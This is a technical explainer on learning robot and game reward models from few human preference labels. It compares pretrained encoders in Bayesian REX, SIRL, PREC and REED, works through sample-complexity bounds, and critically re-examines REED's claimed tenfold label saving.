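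Once the encoder is frozen, later labels can't add anything it has dropped. (REED avoids this by training the encoder on labels and next-state prediction together.)

### Why 64 unknowns should need fewer labels

In a made-up example, a walker has only two features, speed and torso height, and the teacher prefers a clip with feature totals (30, 40) to one with (20, 45). If the teacher makes no errors, then $10w_1 - 5w_2 > 0$, which rules out half of all possible directions for the reward weights $w$. The teacher also prefers (22, 50) to (24, 40), so $-2w_1 + 10w_2 > 0$. Together, the two labels put the ratio $w_2/w_1$ between 0.2 and 2, which leaves 52 of the original 360 degrees. Two labels could not narrow down a network with a hundred thousand free weights this far.

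Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general bound. They assume that the true reward is exactly $\theta^{*\top}\phi$ for $d$ features known in advance, and that the teacher answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities. No feature vector may be longer than $L$, and $\theta^*$ may not be longer than $B$. (Its entries must also sum to zero, which removes an ambiguity that comparisons can't resolve.) Let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in comparison $i$, and $\hat\theta$ the weight vector that best fits $n$ comparisons. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

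$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted difference between two compared options. On the right, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a reward difference of $LB$. $\gamma$ is small when rewards can differ so much that the answer is nearly certain, and such answers give little information about the size of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also state a version for whole trajectories, which uses feature totals in place of single feature vectors.

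For a fixed error, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $d + \log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence the logarithm is 3.0, so the expression equals 67 for 64 features. PEBBLE's reward networks end in a layer of 256 units, and a weighted sum of 256 frozen features would need 259/67, or 3.9, times as many comparisons as 64 features would. A weighted sum of the 28,224 raw pixel values would need about 420 times as many. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, whatever the number of features.

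These ratios compare loose guarantees. If $C$ and $LB$ are both 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 with 64 features takes about 6,900 comparisons. With 66 comparisons the bound is 5.1, although the limits on $L$ and $B$ alone keep the error below 4. At realistic budgets, the bound supports the claim that fewer features need fewer labels but is too loose to predict how many. A tighter analysis wouldn't remove the dependence on $d$, because Zhu and colleagues show that, for some sets of features, no method can make the policy's shortfall shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

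Bayesian REX fits the assumptions poorly. Its encoder is trained on the same rankings that later determine $w$, and those rankings come from the game score, so they contain no errors. The 66 comparisons also provide less information than 66 separate labels, since an ordering of 12 games carries at most 29 bits. More seriously, the feature totals of 12 games can differ in at most 11 independent directions, so the rankings leave at least 53 of the 64 directions in $w$ unconstrained. The bound doesn't reflect this because its left side averages only over compared pairs.

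### When the reward is not a weighted sum of the features

Suppose the teacher wants the walker to move at 1 m/s, and speed is the only feature. The teacher prefers a clip at 1 m/s to clips at 0 and 2 m/s. A positive weight on speed wrongly ranks the 2 m/s clip above the 1 m/s clip, and a negative weight wrongly ranks the 0 m/s clip above the 1 m/s clip. With ten thousand labels split evenly between the two pairs, the best-fitting weight is zero, and the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The bound, under which the error shrinks towards zero, applies only if some weight vector gives the true reward, and here none does.

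If the encoder also supplied the square of the speed, the reward $2v - v^2$ would score the three clips 0, 1 and 0, and a few labels would be enough. But nobody knows in advance which squares and products a teacher's reward will need. Adding all of them to 64 features gives 2,144 features, and the bound requires 32 times as many comparisons. The alternative is to put a small nonlinear network on top of the frozen features, but this brings back thousands of weights that must be learned from the labels.

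A correct feature set doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem where the true reward is linear, yet choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Actions that the data hardly cover cause this loss, because their estimated rewards can be much too high. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method that evaluates each policy under the worst reward function still compatible with the labels.

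### The Atari results

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five games, with the encoder pre-trained on the ranking loss only, the four label-free tasks only, or both. Each score below is an average over 30 plays. T-REX, their earlier method, trains a whole reward network on the rankings. Each version of Bayesian REX has two scores, one from the average reward and one from the best-fitting reward. The table gives the higher of the two because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which reward.

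| Game | Best recorded game | T-REX | Ranking loss only | Label-free tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The agent beat the best recorded game every time with both kinds of pre-training, but with label-free features alone it fell short of that game on Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders, scoring zero on Enduro. The agent therefore needed the rankings to shape the features as well as to weight them.

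The label-free tasks helped less consistently. Adding them to the ranking loss raised the score by 37% on Beam Rider, lowered it by 25% on Space Invaders, and changed it by less than 10% on the other games. These scores are averages over 30 plays, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

These experiments don't measure whether frozen features reduce the number of labels needed. Every version used the same 12 ranked games, so the results don't show how performance changes with the number of labels. The system also made no queries while the agent was learning, and no run chose its pairs by disagreement. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five T-REX networks, but used it to estimate uncertainty, not to select queries. The experiments therefore don't show whether frozen features save labels beyond what disagreement sampling saves.

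They do show what can go wrong when a reward is learned from a few rankings using features that track time. Brown and colleagues used the learned reward to evaluate an agent that does nothing. In Seaquest, this agent scores zero but survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps. Its predicted return was 2,472, compared with 56 for a partly trained agent that scored 888 points in 2,265 steps. Both agents therefore received about 0.025 per step. Better players presumably lasted longer in the recorded games, so a reward for staying alive would have been enough to explain the ranking.

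A pessimistic estimate of return revealed the same problem in Beam Rider. The idle agent had the highest average predicted return, but its 5th percentile over the sampled rewards was −1,557, compared with 32 for the best partly trained agent. In Seaquest, even the idle agent's 5th percentile was higher, at 843 compared with 25. When Brown and colleagues added one idle game to the ranking and repeated the inference, the idle agent's predicted return fell to −322.

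One well-chosen recording had resolved what 66 comparisons left open, so choosing what to ask about still matters when the features are frozen, and it may even be easier. Zhu and colleagues point out that with fixed features, a program can search directly for pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by past comparisons. This search doesn't need an ensemble, so shared pretrained weights are not an obstacle.

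### Features that predict the world and features people care about

None of the four pre-training tasks uses information about what people want. A robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table moves the same way whether or not there is a laptop underneath, so an encoder trained to predict the arm's motion can leave out the laptop, even though its owner cares a great deal about it. If the features omit the laptop, the reward model gets the same input for two clips that differ only in whether the mug passes over the laptop, so it must give them the same reward however many labels it is trained on.

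Autoencoding is less likely to leave out the laptop, but it also keeps the lighting, the grain of the table and the angle of every joint. The learner then has to work out from the teacher's labels that most of these features don't matter, and with few labels some irrelevant feature will happen to match the teacher's choices. Brown and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their safety estimates assume good features, and they leave the problem of detecting when a relevant feature is missing to future work.

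The objection applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. In Walker-walk, the reward depends on the body's height, posture and speed, which a dynamics model also has to represent. Benchmarks like this make dynamics-based features look better than they would in a household, where the reward may depend on the value of an object or on who is in the room.

### SIRL: asking which behaviours are alike

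*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gets the features from people instead. A person watches three robot motions and picks the two most alike. Two paths that both stay low over the table and far from the laptop should count as similar even if one goes left and the other right. The answers don't depend on which path the person currently prefers, so the same features can serve different people and tasks.

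The encoder $\phi$ maps a whole motion $\xi$ to a short vector, and training minimises a triplet loss:

$$\max\big(\lVert \phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_P) \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_N) \rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_P$ are the two similar motions, $\xi_N$ is the odd one out, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the squared distance from $\xi_A$ is 4 to $\xi_P$ and 1 to $\xi_N$. The loss is then 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Training pulls the similar pair together and pushes the odd one away until its squared distance from $\xi_A$ exceeds that of $\xi_P$ by at least the margin. Each answer enters the loss twice, once with each of the similar motions as $\xi_A$. Bobu and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a small nonlinear reward network on ordinary preference labels.

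Bobu and colleagues first tested this with simulated people on a small grid world and on a seven-jointed robot arm, where each motion is a list of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people cared about four features, which for the arm were its height above the table, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. The other encoders came from autoencoding, from preference labels by one or several simulated people, or from untrained random weights. Methods that learned from people received equal numbers of pre-training answers, between 100 and 1,000. They then trained reward models for 20 new rewards, with 10 to 190 preference labels each, and measured how often the models correctly predicted held-out preferences.

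With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL predicted preferences better than every alternative on both the grid and the robot arm. With 100 answers, it did no better than chance on the arm. The autoencoder did about as well as the other baselines on the grid but far worse on the arm, and starting SIRL from it helped on the grid but hurt on the arm. These results are the most direct evidence here for the feature-mismatch objection, but they concern only autoencoding, since Bobu and colleagues didn't test an encoder trained on dynamics.

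Two of their other findings suggest caution about freezing an encoder. Every method except SIRL worked better when the encoder kept training on the preference labels. Untrained random features also often beat features learned from other people's preferences, which suggests that learning the wrong bias can be worse than learning none.

Ten people then each gave 100 similarity answers for a simpler version of the arm task with two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Each also answered 100 preference questions about an assigned scenario, such as one where there is smoke in the kitchen and the robot should stay high above the table. Bobu and colleagues trained each person's reward model on 70 of these preference labels and tested it on the other 30. The features learned from the pooled similarity answers were about twice as good as random ones at predicting the two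 true features. They also helped predict preferences (p = 0.025), including for people whose similarity answers the encoder hadn't been trained on (p = 0.043). The gain was much smaller than in simulation.

Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle, and some struggled when two motions matched on one feature but not on the other. Bobu and colleagues had told the participants which features mattered. They concede that this "almost 'engineered'" what people had in mind, so the study doesn't show that similarity answers would reveal features nobody had named.

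### The cost of the similarity answers

The encoder in the user study needed 1,000 similarity answers before anyone had stated a preference. Split among the ten participants, that is 100 answers each on top of 70 preference labels, so SIRL reduces the number of answers only if a reward model without it would need more than 170 labels to predict equally well. With a hundred users, the extra falls to ten answers each. A similarity question also takes longer to watch than a preference question, because it shows three motions instead of two.

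The results don't show whether it was worthwhile. In the user study, the random-feature baseline received the same 70 preference labels but nothing in place of the 1,000 similarity answers. In simulation, the preference-trained encoders got equal pre-training, but their labels were about other rewards. No baseline could use the whole query budget on the reward under test, as someone with a single task would. Bobu and colleagues also drew their questions at random and suggest choosing more informative ones as future work, so there is no comparison with disagreement sampling here either. Finally, the results are accuracies on held-out preferences, and the merging-traffic task showed that higher accuracy needn't lead to a better policy.

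### One encoder for thirty users

An encoder trained without labels can be shared across users. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use one frozen encoder for all users and fit small reward networks, called decoders, to groups of users with similar tastes. They argue that a separate policy for each user would be too costly to validate for devices such as medical exoskeletons, while a single policy for everyone would neglect minorities.

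The PREC method trains the encoder to predict how the robot's state will change in the next step, given the current state and action. It then alternates between assigning each user to the decoder that best explains that user's labels and retraining each decoder on its assigned users, with everyone else's labels counting one twentieth as much. Including these other labels keeps a decoder with few users from overfitting. The decoders are nonlinear, with about 33,000 weights in each network, so they can express a target speed, but the bound for weighted sums no longer applies.

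Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom marked 50 or 100 single clips as good or bad rather than comparing clips. They scored satisfaction from 0 to 1 by how well the resulting behaviour matched a user's tastes. When they replaced the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network, average satisfaction fell from 0.77 to 0.64 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 0.58 to 0.51 on Walker2d and from 0.47 to 0.42 on Ant, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 on HalfCheetah. The encoder therefore helps at a fixed number of labels, by an amount that depends on the robot. Kim and colleagues don't estimate how many labels the encoder saves, and they chose the clips at random rather than by a disagreement rule.

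Much of PREC's advantage over individual reward models comes from pooling labels. When 30 users in three groups give 50 labels each, a decoder learns from about 500 labels on average. On Hopper, PREC did much better than individual models when users gave 10 to 50 labels each, but at 500 labels each the individual models had the highest average satisfaction.

The test also avoids the feature-mismatch problem. The scripted users differ only in how they weigh three properties of the robot's motion, such as stable posture, steady direction and keeping to a target speed. A program can compute all three from the robot's states and actions, so an encoder trained to predict the next state probably keeps them. Kim and colleagues plan to try real users and physical robots next.

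## How REED trains a reward network to predict the next state

REED, short for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics, uses unlabelled experience to improve the reward network throughout training. Between rounds of preference questions, the network learns from every stored transition to predict the next state from the current state and action. The layers trained on this task also produce the vector from which the network computes the reward. The workshop paper *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced the method, and Metcalf and colleagues extended it to camera images for the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning.

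### Three hypotheses about why dynamics should help

Metcalf and colleagues start from the idea that people judge actions by their outcomes. A teacher comparing two clips of a walker probably judges how the torque at its left knee moves the body, not the torque itself. An ordinary reward network scores each state-action pair separately, and its training data don't include what happened next.

The REED paper proposes three hypotheses. The first is that a reward model has to represent how states, actions and next states are related before it can learn preferences about transitions. The second is that next-state prediction helps the model generalise between states and actions with similar outcomes. The third is that rewards change less from one update to the next if the model trains on everything the policy has experienced, not only the labelled clips.

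The first hypothesis is easy to overstate, because in a deterministic simulator the state and action determine the next state, so an ordinary network can already represent any reward that depends on the outcome. Finding that reward from 50 labels is difficult, and the second hypothesis is therefore the main reason to expect label savings. The third is mainly about the policy, which has trouble learning when the reward for the same behaviour keeps changing.

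### From a state and an action to a predicted next state

PEBBLE's reward network joins the state and action into one input, so it has no separate encoding of the state. REED needs one because the prediction target is the network's own encoding of the next state. If the target also included the next action, both the target and the reward function would depend on the policy's next choice. REED therefore encodes the state and action separately, then joins the encodings. The table gives the sizes for the walker.

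| Part | Output | Trained on next-state prediction | Trained on preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encoder $f_s$ | 20 numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Action encoder $f_a$ | 10 numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion network $f_{sa}$, three layers | 256 numbers, written $z^{sa}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Next-state predictor $g_d$, one linear layer | 20 numbers | Yes | No |
| Projection head $h_{pro}$, one linear layer | 5 numbers | Yes | No |
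| Prediction head $h_{pre}$, one linear layer | 5 numbers | Yes, with the first of the two losses | No |
| Reward layer, linear with a squashing function | 1 score | No | Yes |

REED keeps the next-state predictor simple so that information about the next state has to be in $z^{sa}$, where the reward layer can use it. Bayesian REX uses linear prediction layers for the same reason.

For each stored transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the network computes a prediction $\hat y$ and a target $y$:

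$$\hat y = h_{pre}\big(h_{pro}(g_d(z^{sa}_t))\big), \qquad y = h_{pro}\big(f_s(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The target passes through the same state encoder and projection head as the prediction, but no gradient flows back along that path. Training treats $y$ as a fixed list of numbers and corrects only the layers that produced $\hat y$. (The state encoder is among them, since it also encodes $s_t$, so the targets still drift as training goes on.)

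When scoring behaviour, the reward network uses only the two encoders, the fusion network and the reward layer, without the heads or the next-state predictor. Its input is still just a state and an action.

### The two losses on one small example

Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses because they expected the benefit not to depend on the choice. The first, which they call distillation, is the negative cosine similarity between prediction and target, where sg (stop-gradient) marks the quantity that training holds fixed:

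$$L_{SS} = -\cos\big(\hat y, \mathrm{sg}(y)\big)$$

Suppose the prediction is (3, 4) and the target is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the loss is −0.96. The loss depends only on the vectors' directions, so a prediction of (6, 8) gives the same loss. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when both vectors point in the same direction.

The second loss is contrastive. It treats prediction as a multiple-choice question, with the next states of other transitions in the batch as the wrong answers. In its standard form, slightly simplified, it is

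$$L_C = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y, y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate next states, including the true one. This version drops the prediction head. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in cosine count, and Metcalf and colleagues set it to 0.005, which multiplies every cosine by 200.

Suppose the prediction has a cosine of 0.96 with the true next state, and 0.955 and 0.94 with two other candidate states. Dividing by the temperature of 0.005 gives 192, 191 and 188. The true state's share is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) = 0.72, so the loss is 0.33. At a temperature of 1, the three candidates would have nearly equal shares and the loss would be 1.09. The low temperature therefore makes the loss sensitive to small differences in direction between next states.

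(As Metcalf and colleagues print the formula, the sum leaves out the true next state. The loss in the example would then be −0.95, but the comparison in the next paragraph comes out the same way.)

### How a constant encoder beats an informative one

Now suppose the state encoder gives every state the same vector, so that the target is always (4, 3). The remaining layers soon learn to output (4, 3) too, which gives a cosine of 1 and a distillation loss of −1. This is better than the −0.96 of a network that had learned something about the walker. The contrastive loss, however, is worse, at ln 3 = 1.10 instead of 0.33, because all three candidates have a cosine of 1 and each gets a third of the total. This loss can fall only if the encoder gives different next states different vectors.

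The stop-gradient is meant to keep distillation from reaching the constant solution. Without it, training can reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions, which makes the targets less informative. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested this on photographs with the same kind of loss. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1 and every output became constant. A classifier trained on the features scored 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand categories, compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a similar effect in small image classifiers, where the distance between representations levelled off above zero with a stop-gradient and kept shrinking towards zero without one.

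But the constant solution still scores −1, so the stop-gradient only makes training less likely to end there. REED with distillation often collapsed to this constant solution on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks when the network received numerical states. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of those states, whose average cosine over the whole buffer was 0.9. For vectors that similar, one fixed prediction in the average direction has an average cosine of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the target. A network could therefore reach a loss of about −0.95 without using the state or the action, and learning how the arm moves would lower the loss by only another 0.05. With camera images, the average cosine was 0.7, and distillation didn't collapse.

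The two papers describe the failure differently. In the conference version, the encoder becomes a constant function and ignores actions. In the workshop version, the encoder copies the state unchanged. Copying works because an arm hardly moves in one step, so the current state is already a good guess at the next. The reward model can't tell states apart with a constant encoder, but it still can with a copying encoder, which has only failed to learn what actions do. Chen and He's diagnostic would distinguish the two cases by measuring how much each output number varies across inputs after the vectors are scaled to length 1. The variation is zero if the encoder has collapsed to a constant, and close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for well-spread vectors with $d$ numbers, or 0.45 for the walker's five.

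The contrastive loss rules out a constant encoder but protects less well against copying the current state. When the other candidates come from distant moments in the buffer, the current state is usually closer to the true next state than to any of them, so copying it usually picks the right candidate.

REED's design may also have made collapse more likely. It adapts SPR, a method that Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* to help game-playing agents learn from less experience. SPR normally computes its targets with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the current encoder's weights. Schwarzer and colleagues used the current encoder for the targets only when they also randomly distorted the input images. Without distortions, they kept the slow encoder and added noise inside the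 network. REED uses the current encoder without image distortions or added noise. More recent work with SPR, such as *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), still uses a slow encoder. Chen and He's results are evidence against this explanation because they avoided collapse without a slow encoder, though they too distorted their images. Running REED on Meta-World with a slow target encoder would help settle the question.

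SPR also predicts five steps ahead, while REED predicts one. Metcalf and colleagues found that predicting further ahead made no real difference for numerical states. For Meta-World images, however, they used five steps because neighbouring frames barely differ.

### What happens at each feedback session

Training begins with PEBBLE's exploration phase, which here lasts 9,000 steps. After that, the program pauses the policy at regular intervals (every 20,000 steps for the walker) and goes through the same sequence:

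1. It adds the new transitions to the next-state dataset.
2. It trains the encoders, the fusion network and the prediction layers on next-state prediction, and copies the shared weights into the reward model.
3. It continues as PEBBLE does, choosing questions by ensemble disagreement and then training on the labels. This last step updates the shared layers as well as the reward layer.

With 50 labels in total, the walker's teacher answers five questions per session for ten sessions. Before the first five answers, REED trains each network for 20 passes over about 9,000 transitions in batches of 12, which is 15,000 updates. By the tenth session the buffer holds about 189,000 transitions, and the same 20 passes take 315,000 updates. REED uses more computation to reduce the number of labels needed, and Metcalf and colleagues list the extra time as a limitation.

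REED alternates between next-state training and preference training rather than combining them in one loss, so each can partly undo the other. Metcalf and colleagues saw signs of this on the task of sweeping an object into a hole, where too much next-state training made the preference predictions less accurate. They reduced next-state training to every fifth update of the reward model. Redundant data make the problem worse, because the network tends to overfit when the buffer is full of nearly identical transitions.

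### How the order can change the questions

In PEBBLE, the first questions come from networks whose weights are all random. In REED, only the reward layers are random at that point, because the layers below them have already trained on the exploration data. This could make disagreement sampling more useful from the start.

To see why, suppose $z^{sa}$ is a single number shared by three networks, whose random reward weights are 1, −0.5 and 0.2. If two clips with very different outcomes have totals that differ by 2, the networks' probabilities of preferring the first clip are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.60, with a variance of 0.063. If two clips with nearly the same outcome have totals that differ by 0.1, the probabilities are 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, with a variance of about 0.0002. The program would select the first pair for labeling, even though no network has yet learned which clip is better. It would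 also tend to skip pairs that look identical to a person, such as those that troubled Hejna and Sadigh's human teachers.

In practice, REED uses three reward networks, each with its own encoders and next-state training, which avoids the problem of identical pretrained copies.

From the second session on, next-state training changes $z^{sa}$ before the new labels arrive, but the reward layer keeps the weights it learned for the old version until then. The program therefore chooses its questions using reward layers that no longer quite fit their inputs, and some of the disagreement may come from this mismatch rather than from gaps in the labels.

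Metcalf and colleagues used disagreement sampling in all their experiments and didn't test REED with random pairs. REED might reduce the number of labels needed by selecting more informative pairs or by learning more from each label, and their results can't separate these two effects.

### How one label can inform another situation

Three invented moments from the walker's experience illustrate the second hypothesis. In A, the torso leans backwards and the torque at the hip brings it upright. In B, the torso leans forwards and an opposite torque brings it upright. In C, the torso leans forwards and the torque pushes it further, so the walker falls. A and B have the same outcome, ignoring speeds, even though their states and actions differ. C starts in the same state as B but has a different outcome.

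Suppose next-state training has given A the vector (1.0, 0.2), B the vector (0.9, 0.3) and C the vector (−0.2, 1.0). For simplicity, each clip lasts one step and the example omits the squashing function. The reward layer's weights start at zero, so the model gives each clip in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The teacher prefers A to C. The correction to the weights is half the difference between their vectors, 0.5 × (1.2, −0.8) = (0.6, −0.4), and with a step size of 1 the new weights are also (0.6, −0.4). A now scores 0.52 and C scores −0.52. B scores 0.42, although it appears in no label, and the model predicts a 72% probability that the teacher would prefer B to C.

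A network that hasn't been trained on dynamics might place B close to C, because the walker leans forwards in both. If B's vector were (−0.1, 0.7), the same label would give B a score of −0.34. The network would then predict only a 54% probability that the teacher prefers B to C, so the teacher would have to provide another label for B.

However, next-state training doesn't guarantee such similar vectors. On the walker, every layer between $z^{sa}$ and the loss is linear and the narrowest has five units, so the loss depends on only five weighted sums of the 256 numbers in $z^{sa}$. Two moments with the same outcome must agree on those sums (up to a common scale, since the cosine ignores length), but their vectors can differ in every other respect, and the reward layer uses all 256 numbers. How similar the vectors become in practice depends on how training changes them along the directions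 that don't affect the loss.

### When the same outcome hides a difference

Suppose a robot arm has already pushed a button all the way in. Nothing moves whether it presses with 5 newtons or 50, and the robot's state contains positions but no forces, so the next state is the same. The teacher can hear the panel creak under the harder press and prefers the gentler one, but only the action distinguishes the two cases.

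Neither loss penalizes an encoder for ignoring the force here. The contrastive loss separates different next states, but both presses lead to the same next state. Suppose the encoder gives both presses the vector (0.5, 0.5). When the teacher prefers the gentle press, the correction to the reward layer is half the difference between the two vectors, which is (0, 0).

If the encoder were frozen, as in Bayesian REX, the reward network could not learn to tell the two presses apart. In REED, the preference loss also trains the encoder, and the force is still in the input, so the labels can teach the encoder to give the two presses different vectors. But REED has no advantage over PEBBLE in learning this distinction, since it has to come from the labels alone. REED may even be at a disadvantage, because the encoder trains again on thousands of transitions before the next few preference questions,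 and next-state prediction does not favor keeping the distinction in transitions where the button is already at its stop.

How serious this is depends on the rest of the data. While the button is still moving, a harder press moves it farther, so the encoder has to represent force in those states to predict the next state well. If it represents force the same way once the button has stopped, the two presses still have different vectors and a few labels are enough.

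## How many labels REED saves, and why

Metcalf and colleagues write in their abstract that REED with 50 preference labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on Quadruped-walk, Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, which would be a tenfold saving in labels. They also ran PEBBLE with several label budgets, and comparing those results with REED's gives a saving by a factor of about 13 on Quadruped-walk, 6 to 7 on Walker-walk and 4 on Cheetah-run. On two robot-arm tasks the factor is between 2 and 3 at the smallest budget, and next-state prediction may not be the cause of that saving.

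### What the experiments compared

Metcalf and colleagues trained ten times, with different random seeds, for each combination of task, method, teacher and label budget. The budgets ranged from 50 to 1,000 labels on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, up to 2,000 on Quadruped-walk, and from 2,500 to 20,000 on two Meta-World tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. Scripted teachers gave all the labels. The results below are for the oracle teacher and numerical states unless stated otherwise.

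PEBBLE and REED both used disagreement sampling, so any labels REED saves are in addition to any saved by that method. But the comparison favours REED in how the settings were chosen. Metcalf and colleagues chose REED's learning rate, batch size and number of training passes separately for each task, but kept PEBBLE's settings from its original experiments, which used at least 400 labels. Some of PEBBLE's weakness at 50 labels could come from settings that nobody had tuned for so few.

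### The label savings, task by task

These are the normalised returns, averaged over the whole of training as before:

| Task | Method | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
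| | REED, distillation | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| | REED, distillation | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | REED, contrastive | 0.83 or 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

(The paper contains two different values for the contrastive version on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels.)

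REED with 50 labels scores at least as high as PEBBLE with 500 only on Quadruped-walk, where REED with distillation scores 0.65 and PEBBLE 0.56. REED falls short by 0.08 on Walker-walk and by 0.16 on Cheetah-run.

To get a label saving, one has to estimate how many labels PEBBLE would need for REED's score. PEBBLE also has a score of 0.59 on Walker-walk with 250 labels. Distillation's 0.66 lies almost halfway between that and the 0.74 PEBBLE reaches with 500, so PEBBLE would need about 367 labels, and the saving is 367/50, or 7.3. The same interpolation for the other entries gives:

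| Task | REED version | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | Distillation | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | over 2 |
| | Contrastive | 6.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 | over 2 |
| Cheetah-run | Distillation | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | over 2 |
| | Contrastive | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | over 2 |
| Quadruped-walk | Distillation | 13 | 8.7 | 7.5 | over 4 |
| | Contrastive | 19 or below 1 | 6.8 | over 10 | over 4 |

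"Over" means REED scored higher than PEBBLE did at its largest budget, 2,000 labels on Quadruped-walk (0.94) and 1,000 on the other tasks. Some of these entries mean very little, such as the one for Cheetah-run, where distillation with 500 labels beats PEBBLE with 1,000 by just 0.01.

The savings are less precise than their decimals imply, because scores vary a lot between runs. Distillation's score of 0.66 on Walker-walk has a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives a standard error of about 0.08 over ten runs. The saving would be tenfold if the score were one standard error higher and fivefold if it were one lower. On Quadruped-walk, distillation leads PEBBLE with 500 labels by only about one standard error, and PEBBLE's score hardly changes between 200 and 500 labels, so a slightly lower score for REED would cut the saving to between fourfold and tenfold. A tenfold saving is therefore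 compatible with the results on both walking tasks, but much less so with those on Cheetah-run, where the shortfall is 1.6 standard errors.

The saving generally shrinks as the budget grows, at least where PEBBLE's curve is still rising. With 200 labels, it is between 1.2 and 4.8 on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. This shrinking is roughly what one would expect if REED's network learns from unlabelled transitions what PEBBLE has to learn from labels, since PEBBLE can catch up when it has enough labels. Quadruped-walk is an exception, and it is also the task where REED's scores rise above 1.

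### Whose score is 0.83?

In the same abstract, Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED reaches 83% of the true-reward performance on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels, against 38% for PEBBLE. But in the main results table of their conference version, 0.83 is the score for Meta-Reward-Net (MRN). Contrastive REED scores 0.31, which is lower than PEBBLE.

The conference table probably swaps the entries for contrastive REED and MRN. It gives MRN a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.12, but the appendix gives exactly those figures for contrastive REED. So does the table in Metcalf and colleagues' earlier workshop version, which doesn't include MRN. Results with the other five teachers also suggest a swap. Contrastive REED scores between 0.49 and 0.80 with those teachers on 50 labels, and it would be odd for a perfect teacher to produce a much worse robot than a teacher who flips a tenth of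 the answers.

The averages at the bottom of the conference table (0.64 for contrastive REED and 0.57 for MRN) don't show whether the entries were swapped, because they follow from the entries as printed. Swapping the entries back would change the averages to 0.69 for contrastive REED and 0.52 for MRN.

Even if 0.83 is correct, it is a poor basis for an estimate, because the contrastive version scored only 0.67 with twice as many labels. The 50-label runs were probably lucky. Distillation's 0.65 is safer to use, and it already gives a saving of 13.

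A few other rows look like copying mistakes. At 1,000 labels on Walker-walk, the two versions of REED have identical means and standard deviations for all six teachers. The same is true at 250 labels on Quadruped-walk, and of PrefPPO (another baseline) with and without REED on Button Press. Sixty independent runs of each method would be very unlikely to match to two digits. None of these rows affects the savings at 50 labels.

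### Is it the dynamics, or would any extra task do?

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether any second task on the unlabelled transitions would help, even one unrelated to dynamics. They replaced next-state prediction with a task on single camera frames. A program jitters and crops a frame, and the network learns to predict the vector of the altered frame from the original. This teaches the encoder to ignore small changes in the picture but nothing about what happens next.
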